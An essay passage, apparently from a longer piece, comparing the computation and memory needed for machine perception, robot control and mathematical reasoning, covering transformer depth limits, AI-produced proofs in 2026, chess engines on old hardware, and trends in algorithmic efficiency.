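The five cups in a shell game have only 120 possible orders, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one. A Commodore 64 could follow any number of swaps, entered one at a time. But *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the hardest problems of this type, including the shell game, for sequences of every length. This result depends on the conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which theorists widely believe but haven't proved. The conjecture is roughly that circuits with a fixed number of layers can do less than circuits whose number of layers grows slowly with the input.

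Chen and colleagues proved a limit in 2024 that needs no such assumption. It applies to a series of look-ups in which each answer determines the next question, such as finding someone's manager, then the manager's manager, and so on. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) gives the condition under which a transformer with L layers must fail at L look-ups:

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

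H is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens. Each head works with d numbers of p bits, and n is the length of the prompt. For a tiny transformer with one head, 64 numbers and 16 bits, the left side is 1,024. With one layer, the proof applies only to prompts of at least 1,024¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁴⁸. With two layers, the minimum is about 10⁷⁷⁰ tokens. The limit is proven, but it doesn't affect any prompt a person could write.

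A transformer can get around its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. To track the order of items as they are swapped, for example, it can write down the new order after each swap, so that it needs only that line and the next swap to continue. With an unlimited chain, a transformer can imitate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

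The chain of reasoning steps often has to be long. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, perhaps 20 for a million tokens, transformers still can't solve problems beyond the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. For a simplified kind of transformer, researchers have proved that multiplying numbers, finding a median, or telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones requires a chain whose length is at least proportional to that of the input.

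The limit on tracking swaps shows up in practice, unlike the formula for look-ups. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small transformers trained on problems of the same mathematical type. With a chain of thought, the transformers were right every time at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. Larger reasoning models, given the problem in words, also fell to the baseline without their chains.

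These limits apply to transformers, not to reasoning in general. The 7-billion-parameter model from earlier performs 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so writing five letters after each of 1,000 swaps would take 7 × 10¹³ operations if each letter were one token. A program written for the job might need 10 instructions per swap, or 10,000 in all. McCarthy had this sort of gap in mind when he blamed heavy computation on programmers' lack of understanding, although the shorter program can only track cups.

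### Which floors matter at human scale

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks, whether they process images or text. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and that no method can do fundamentally better. The textbook method takes about n³. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹², ignoring constants that could make the faster method useless in practice. The limit therefore allows up to a thousandfold saving at this size, and it would not apply to a program that reasons without multiplying large matrices.

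None of these results on time rules out human-level reasoning on a slow computer. The counting argument for memory comes closest to ruling out real machines. If a machine needed all 125 megabytes that Landauer estimated a person remembers, and could not regenerate any of it from a rule, neither a Cray-1 nor a 286 would have enough memory.

But a machine does not have to store the same memories as any particular person, and some of those memories must follow from others. If rules could regenerate nine-tenths of them, the remaining 12.5 megabytes would fit in a 286's memory, leaving 3.5 megabytes for the rules and the reasoning program.

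## The computation used by today's systems for seeing, moving and reasoning

Mathematicians have proved only low minimums for the computing power and memory that real machines need, but programs that see, drive and prove theorems show how much hardware has been enough. At first sight, these programs suggest that perception needs less computing power than thinking, the opposite of the old expectation. The best image network of 2015 would run on a Raspberry Pi, while in September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve one problem in mathematics.

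### Seeing

ResNet-152, the image network that Carlsmith cites, has about 60 million parameters. In 2015, a group of such networks sorted photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Their first five guesses missed the right category for 3.57 percent of the photographs, compared with 5.1 percent for a person who had practiced. One of these networks uses 10¹⁰ operations per photograph, which would take a Raspberry Pi 4B less than a second.

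Neural networks matched people on ImageNet, but Jacob Cannell notes that later tests found they relied on brittle features, made simple mistakes and generally did worse than people on a wider range of pictures.

Newer networks are larger. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures and can handle categories it wasn't trained on. Google's ViT-22B, from 2023, is among the largest vision networks described. Both cut a picture into patches and run each patch through all their parameters, using two operations per parameter.

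- CLIP's image part: 576 patches × 300 million parameters × 2 = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations.
- ViT-22B: 256 patches × 22 billion parameters × 2 = 1.1 × 10¹³ operations.

Many chatbots now read pictures through a vision network attached to a language model. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026 for anyone to download, has a vision network of 400 million parameters. Its language model has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. For example, the vision network might divide a photograph into 4,000 patches and merge them into 1,000 tokens for the language model.

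- Vision network: 4,000 × 400 million × 2 = 3.2 × 10¹² operations.
- Language model: 1,000 × 32 billion × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹³ operations.

The language model uses 20 times as much computation on the picture as the vision network does, before it starts generating an answer. Some of that computation may be perception, such as identifying that a cup is behind a kettle, so the sizes of the two parts don't reliably show how the system's computation is divided between perception and reasoning.

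### Moving

In 2019 Tesla began putting a computer in its cars that it rated at 144 trillion operations a second. In 2025 Nvidia offered carmakers a design for driverless taxis with two of its Thor chips, which together can do about 2,000 trillion. These are simple 8-bit operations, and the ratings are maximums, so the software may use much less. By January 2026, according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, self-driving cars were already much safer than human drivers, so a computer that fits in a car is enough for this one job of seeing and moving.

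Helix, a control system for robots with hands that the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, runs two networks on processors inside the robot. The larger has 7 billion parameters and interprets camera pictures and spoken instructions seven to nine times a second. If it handles 500 tokens each time, it needs about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. The smaller has 80 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many, and adjusts the joints, including those in the fingers, 200 times a second. This suggests that fine control may not need a large network, although Helix is far less dexterous than a human.

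Robots cannot simply use bigger models, because they have to act quickly. In *Ultra Instinct*, Eric Jang of the robot maker 1X notes that a chatbot takes about half a second to begin its answer, so it can react only once or twice a second. People decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second. Cannell estimated in 2022 that processors small and cool enough for a robot could read at most a few hundred gigabytes a second from memory. At 200 GB/s, a robot making ten decisions a second could read 20 GB for each one. The 32 billion parameters that Kimi K2.5 uses for one token take up 16 GB at 4 bits each, so the robot would have time for only one token per decision. It would also need about 500 GB of memory to hold the rest of the model. A robot could send its camera images to a data center instead, but it would have to wait for the reply.

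Jang expects the solution to be a model with fast and slow parts, which can detect a flash of surprise on someone's face while it reasons carefully about what to say. This is difficult partly because of the volume of input, and he knows of no method that can compress all of a person's sensory input into a few tokens in real time.

### Reasoning

Kimi K2.5 performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 did. Reasoning models use a lot of computation mainly because they write so many tokens. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its R1 model averaged 23,000 tokens per question on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. At Kimi K2.5's rate, that would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per question.

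Research problems can take millions of times more computation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

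OpenAI first gave its agents a range of famous problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. This persuaded OpenAI to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite, and the researchers passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

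Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

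OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the model, which was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If each token took as many operations as a Kimi K2.5 token, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰, the 130 billion tokens took about 8 × 10²¹ operations. The true figure may be several times higher, and this estimate excludes the operations used to read messages and web pages.

Most of the other results were much cheaper. OpenAI released ten proofs in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at about $2,000. The wording suggests that this covers all ten, but Willison (2026) reads it as under $2,000 for each. Even at $2,000 per proof, the money would buy 40 million tokens for each one at Astra's price, about 1/3,000 of the number used for Navier–Stokes.

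In October OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

These averages cover only the successes. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, and Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) counts 706 significant results. If the failures took as long as the successes, each significant result took about 17 hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting the failed attempts. The August figures also leave out failures. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major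 Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledging that the company had tried other major problems without success.

There is no comparable token count for the autumn's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture that helps explain how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he had worked on it for months with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

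Checking the proof, which is easier than finding one, took surprisingly little computation. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program finished in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, running 64 threads (streams of instructions) at once. At 3 billion instructions a second per thread, that is about 4 × 10¹³ instructions, which the PDP-10 could have carried out in 14 months. But the program also needed about 50 GB of memory. Another checker took nearly 28 minutes on 80 threads, which is about ten times as much computation.

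| Task | System | Operations | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort one picture | ResNet-152 | 10¹⁰ | 0.12 GB |
| Read one picture | CLIP's image part | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.6 GB |
| Read one picture | ViT-22B | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 44 GB |
| Read one picture and pass it to a language model | Kimi K2.5 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 500 GB |
| Control a robot for one second | Helix | about 6 × 10¹³ | 14 GB |
| Drive for one second | Tesla's 2019 computer | up to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | depends on software |
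| Drive for one second | Two Nvidia Thor chips | up to 2 × 10¹⁵ | depends on software |
| Solve one contest question | Kimi K2.5, writing 23,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 500 GB |
| Solve Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's agents | 8 × 10²¹, if each token costs the same as Kimi K2.5's | unknown |

(The memory figures assume 16 bits per parameter, or 4 bits for Kimi K2.5.)

### Whether reasoning really uses more

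The proof at the bottom of the table took about a trillion times as many operations as classifying a picture at the top, but they were spread over days rather than an instant. Tesla's computer can do as many operations as the contest question requires in ten seconds of driving, and the two Thor chips can do them in less than a second. Running at full speed, the two chips could do as many operations as the whole Navier–Stokes effort in about seven weeks, assuming OpenAI's model needed as many operations per token as Kimi K2.5. If it needed ten times as many, the chips would take about 16 months.

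Perception and movement require faster computation than reasoning because a moving car has to react in time, while a proof can be worked out slowly. A hard reasoning problem can still use more computation in total. A car's computer is fast enough to run the language model Kimi K2.5, but it would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory to hold it.

It isn't clear how much of that memory is for reasoning. A model with a trillion parameters stores facts such as the capital of Mongolia and the plots of novels, along with whatever it uses to draw conclusions. Small reasoning models give a better idea of how far reasoning can be separated from knowledge. Separating them would probably have been difficult for the Riemann hypothesis, since the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

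The vision figures are also too low to represent human sight, because naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of it. People also use their eyes to judge distance, follow moving things and guide their hands. The car computers give a better idea of how much computation this takes. They can perform at least a thousand times as many operations per second as ResNet-152 would need to classify ten pictures a second, although they also handle several cameras and plan the route. The faster of the two designs can perform twice as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain.

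Nobody can yet do the same calculation for household work, because no robot does it as well as a person. When 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. In January 2026, Figure showed a robot with a newer version of Helix unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, which is impressive for a robot, though an ordinary ten-year-old can do it too. Comparing Helix with the systems that prove theorems can't show whether housework or theorem proving needs more hardware, because machines now prove theorems better than nearly everyone but don't yet match people at housework.

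Budgets also distort the comparison. A carmaker has to keep the cost of its computer within the price of a car and run it off the battery, while OpenAI could spend millions of dollars on one famous problem. If companies could earn as much from a perfect pair of robot hands and had the data to train them, they might well use a building full of processors to run each pair.

### Vision and language networks beside the brain

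Cannell tried to avoid some of these problems by comparing networks with the brain regions that do similar work. He multiplied the computing speed of each brain or network by the time it spent learning, to estimate how many operations it performed during training. For people, he counted learning time up to about age 30.

Training large language models has taken a similar amount of computation to what Cannell estimates for the brain's language regions. He estimates that these regions make up a tenth of the human brain and use 10²⁴ operations. Training took 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google DeepMind. Cannell also cites brain-imaging studies in which language networks and these regions seem to represent words in similar ways. In some tests, the best networks' activity accounted for all the brain activity that any model could have explained.

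For vision, he puts CLIP at 10²¹ operations, the same as the visual cortex of an owl monkey, and judges its ability to be somewhere between the monkey's and a person's. He gives no separate figure for human vision, but if the human visual cortex is also a tenth of the brain, his method gives 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times as many as CLIP.

This could mean that machines learn to see with far less computation than people do, or that CLIP does only a small part of what the visual cortex does. Cannell's figures partly support the second explanation, since he estimates that sorting things into categories involves about 10 percent of the neurons used for vision. Even after allowing for that, a hundredfold gap remains. The gap is hard to interpret because he ranked CLIP by judgment rather than measurement, and his estimates for brains are rough.

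The computation needed to run the networks is easier to compare. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to generate one token, the same as CLIP needs to process one image. People speak about three tokens a second and take in about ten images a second, so at a human pace the vision network would use about three times as much computation as the language network. Machine reasoning came to need so much more computation than machine vision only when language models began generating thousands of tokens before answering.

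### The argument over Moravec's paradox now

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organization Epoch AI, predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research sooner than most other work. He made this prediction before any of the proofs described here. He also expected software engineering, novel writing and much of high-level management to be automated early. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be replaced later because their work depends on skilled hands.

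Erdil thought Moravec's evolutionary explanation was incomplete because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. He argued that a skill is hard for machines to match if it is old and has made a large difference to survival and reproduction throughout its history. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal gains little by being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. He agreed with Moravec that general reasoning is too recent to meet the first condition.

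He also explained why people find the paradox surprising. They judge a task hard if the best performers are far ahead of everyone else, as in mathematics. Walking looks easy because nearly everyone can do it, but people may walk about equally well only because evolution has already removed most of the differences in ability.

Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about the same as one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. The leading AI systems already used more computation than that, and far more data, without matching people at everything. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, especially those that brains have been evolving to do the longest. If that's right, machines now use extra hardware for perception and movement to make up for poor programs, and they could need much less as the programs improve.

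His forecast has done well so far in mathematics. But he describes the argument behind it as "first-principles reasoning" in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, and one good prediction is weak evidence for it. Machines might have reached mathematics first for reasons unrelated to evolution. A computer can check a proof in Lean and give the model immediate feedback, and mathematicians have written down much of their work. Plumbers have written down much less of theirs, and a robot that practices on real pipes learns slowly and breaks things.

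Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone has properly tested the paradox, suggested in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that AI improves quickly at chess because the rules determine who won, while nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. He thought reasoning programs did well in closed domains like chess and badly in open ones, and he described reasoning that could replace human experts in law or scientific research as "very much unsolved".

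The proofs of 2026 have made that judgment outdated for mathematical research, but they fit his explanation. He also warned against taking comfort from slow progress in robotics, since a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the more modest claim that how hard a task is for people is mostly unrelated, not inversely related, to how hard it is for machines.

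Some tasks that are still difficult for machines involve neither seeing nor moving. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, treats common sense and the ability to act independently as today's version of the paradox. After the Riemann proof, Williams wondered whether a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding doesn't require keen eyesight or motor skill, and almost any definition of reasoning would include it. If it is harder for machines than number theory, that is probably because it requires knowing what matters to the people involved, which a faster processor would not provide.

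## How the hardware needed for a fixed level of skill has fallen

Hardware figures for today's systems will go out of date, because later programs often do the same job on less hardware. Chess has the longest record of this, and its ratings can be used to compare programs written decades apart. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points.

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the best chess programs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Moravec credits a few good ideas and stored openings and endings, but especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. Later programs have shown that playing at Deep Blue's level takes much less computing power than Deep Blue used.

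### Chess on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how strong a later program, Stockfish 8, would have been on 1990s computers. Hippke had it play thousands of games against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions, and calculated how much each cut lowered its rating. Hippke first estimated that Stockfish would match Kasparov at 68 MIPS, about the speed of an Intel 486 from 1994.

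In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke replaced general speed ratings with records of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors. This moved the date to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's match, still on an ordinary home computer. The chess programs that people actually ran on home computers didn't reach that level until around 2006.

The table gives some of Hippke's ratings and the time a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would need for each, at its measured speed of 6,200 positions a second.

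| Positions examined per move | Rating | Time per move on the Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 47 minutes |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 3 minutes |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 22 seconds |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 11 seconds |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 3 seconds |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 0.7 seconds |

By this table, playing at Kasparov's rating of about 2,860 requires about 85,000 positions per move, which take 14 seconds on the Pentium. Serious games allow about three minutes per move, so a machine even older than Hippke's date implies seems to be enough. Hippke warns that the speeds matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few, and that the tests did not reproduce the small memories of old computers.

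The savings shrink quickly on slower machines. At the top of the table, cutting the computation sixteenfold lowers Stockfish's rating by 97 points, but the same cut from 68,000 positions lowers it by 899, to the level of a club player. Hippke expected no future program to improve on this by as much as a thousandfold, because "improvements will never go to infinity", but this is a guess. Stockfish's developers have little reason to tune it for searches this small, so a program designed for small searches might do better.

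Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which ran at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. By Moravec's count, a home computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS. If Stockfish had existed then and run on such a computer, the same argument would have put Kasparov's efficiency at about one in a million. If his efficiency were instead kept at one-thirtieth, the whole brain would be equivalent to about 3,000 MIPS, only three times Moravec's figure for a single retina.

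The match therefore measured how good Deep Blue's program was and cannot support any particular estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec's estimate from the retina may still be right, but the match no longer provides independent evidence for it. Stockfish also supports McCarthy's suspicion that chess programs used computation to make up for missing ideas, although it still examines tens of thousands of positions where a grandmaster consciously considers a few.

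The saving is smaller against a more ordinary opponent. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed comparing a modern program with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Using Hippke's measurements, he calculated that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to well under a thousandth, so by this measure faster chips mattered more than better programs. But old programs can hardly reach the 2015 standard of play on any computer, so at that level better programs mattered more.

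Hippke also ran old programs on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computation as the 2021 version to play equally well, while a good home processor had become only eight times faster over that period. Memory made little difference. Changing the amount of working memory shifted playing strength by only a few rating points, and even a 140-terabyte database of solved endings adds only about 50.

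### Whether chess needs less than an insect's brain

Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's was part of an argument about science. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he thought that very cheap AI, about as sophisticated as a crow, could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. He also thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would greatly outperform people at both.

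Byrnes checked the insect comparison by size, and Hippke's results let us check it by speed. If signals reach each of a honeybee's billion or so synapses at the low rate Carlsmith assumes for people, its brain handles 10⁸ to 10⁹ signals a second. Stockfish at 68 MIPS carries out 6.8 × 10⁷ instructions a second, slightly below that range. But Moravec rated an insect at about 1 MIPS, and on his scale Kasparov's level would take the computing power of dozens of insects. So an insect's brain may well be enough for world-class chess, but the phrase "very much smaller" is harder to support.

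We can't infer from chess how much computation science needs, because chess has fixed rules and a 64-square board, and a program can play it without knowing anything else.

### Logic problems and pictures

Other kinds of reasoning also need less computing power than they used to. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap challenge" for programs that solve satisfiability problems, the kind of logic puzzle in the wedding-seating example. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so about two decades of better programs helped about as much as two decades of faster computers.

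Progress in algorithms is uneven. Ho and colleagues also cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. On problems with a million items, 30 to 43 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware, but many others had stagnated.

In the best-known measurement for images, which Ngo put to Yudkowsky, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to train a network to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving about every 15 months. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 9 months, with a range of 4 to 25. A 9-month halving time would give a 650-fold fall over seven years instead of 44-fold. The 2022 estimate is still in use, for example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026).

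These figures measure training, so they don't directly show how small a computer could run the finished network. An experiment by Andrej Karpathy gives more direct evidence. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, kept it the same size, and used modern training methods to cut its errors by 60 percent. A 1989 computer could have run the improved network as easily as the original.

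### The scaling law for language models

For language models, most measurements start from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, because human writing is not fully predictable. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

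The formula shows how a developer can compensate for a smaller model with more training. Suppose that α and β are both one-third, and that a model with 8 billion parameters has 0.2 of avoidable error because of its size and 0.2 because of limited data.

- Smaller model: with 2.4 billion parameters, the error from size rises to 0.3.
- More text: with eight times as much, the error from data falls to 0.1, so the total stays the same.
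- Training: 8 ÷ 3.4 = 2.4 times as much computation.
- Running: about 3.4 times less computation and memory for each token.

With 1 billion parameters, the error from size alone would reach 0.4, so no amount of text would be enough. The formula gives a minimum size for models built by one method, but a better method could lower that minimum.

Developers routinely make this trade. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by August 2025 developers were training recent models on 20 times as much text per parameter as the 2022 formula recommends.

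Ho and colleagues added time to the formula by assuming that each year's better methods have the same effect as enlarging the model and its training text by a fixed percentage. They fitted this version to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, or about a threefold reduction each year. Growth in computation still contributed more to progress than better methods did.

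The estimate is very uncertain. Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for this result. Parker Whitfill objected that the method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given time. If the best-funded developers also have the best methods, the formula cannot cleanly separate skill from spending, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess is still about tenfold a year, partly because it includes better data and training after the first stage. He gives an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

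One of his examples also shows how much smaller models have become. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It has about 22 billion parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-3.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the threefold yearly improvement mostly helped people with large computers. Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed the main inventions of that period one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most inventions saved less than half of the computation. Even with generous allowances for untested factors, such as better data, the total gain at small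 scale was less than 100-fold.

They traced most of the difference to two changes that save more computation as models grow. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was Hoffmann's advice to increase data and parameters together, which replaced OpenAI's earlier advice to put more of the extra computation into parameters. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch to transformers cuts the computation needed by an estimated factor of 352, the new balance of data and parameters by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, which multiply to about 3,400.

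For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, which an RTX 4090 can do in a little over two minutes, the gain might be only 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement Gundlach and colleagues expect from ten years of better chips.

The experiments used small transformers, with at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending their trend across about five powers of ten. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating", but he thinks the result, along with better data, helps explain how models could have improved so quickly when their designs changed so little.

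Patel and Han tested that explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) by pairing model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations of training, the newest text cut the computation needed for a given level of skill 12-fold, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over the six years, a much slower rate than threefold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have no room for useless text.

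These findings are bad news for anyone hoping to train a good model on a home computer. They matter less for running one, because a small model may have had a very large amount of training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that better methods explain much of the progress in small models, while the best models improved mostly because their training computation grew nearly 5,000-fold.

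Mathematics may also differ from other subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that models from 2022 to 2026 could reach with a given amount of initial training. On four of six tests, limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. This fits the idea that a program can learn to reason better without learning many more facts. The measure leaves out extra computation used in later training or in writing longer chains of thought.

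### How soon a gaming card catches up

The cost of running a model has fallen quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better methods accounted for a 3.2-fold drop a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8.

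Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed an even faster trend in 2024, which they called the "densing law". They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number the model has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three months.

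Epoch AI's data for 2025 include a fall at least that fast. In January, a model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond with 33 billion parameters. By August, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61 percent with 4.2 billion, an eightfold reduction in less than seven months. But the smaller model did much worse on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, scoring 52 percent to the larger model's 74.

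This trend cannot last long. If parameter counts kept halving every three months, by the end of 2026 a model with 27 million parameters would match a 7-billion-parameter model from the end of 2024. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model would take up 14 megabytes and fit in the memory of a 286. A year later, an equivalent model would take up less than one megabyte, which is too little to hold the facts needed for a broad exam, since unrelated facts take up room in any program.

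Epoch AI also measured how long gaming computers take to match the performance of the best models. In August 2025 it found that models able to run on one RTX 5090, a graphics card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75 percent OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the delay may be somewhat longer in practice.

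Epoch AI's later comparisons cover open models of any size, many of which are far too big for one card. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones, and in October it estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk promoting AI on personal computers, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on an RTX 5090 gaming card would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in about 18 months. If that's right, the delay for a gaming card is now longer than it was in 2025.

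A graphics card running a model that matches a large model's test scores still cannot do as much work. An RTX 4090 running a 32-billion-parameter model at full arithmetic speed would take more than three and a half years to write the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes, assuming the model were good enough for the task.

### What Claude Shannon would have paid

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how to predict the next word of an English text from statistics, which is also the basic task of a language model. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* calculates the cost of training a modern model on the hardware of his time. The training takes about 10²⁶ operations. ENIAC, completed in 1946, did about 500 operations a second and ran for nine years.

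- One ENIAC: 500 operations a second for nine years = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations.
- Machines needed: 10²⁶ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 7 × 10¹⁴.
- Cost: about $12 million each in today's money, including electricity = about $9 × 10²¹.

That is about 70 million times what the world now produces in a year. With the fastest supercomputer of 2012 the training would have cost $12 billion, and in 2026 it costs about $105 million. (The essay describes the fall from 1946 to 2012 as 719 trillion-fold, but its own totals give about 700 billion.)

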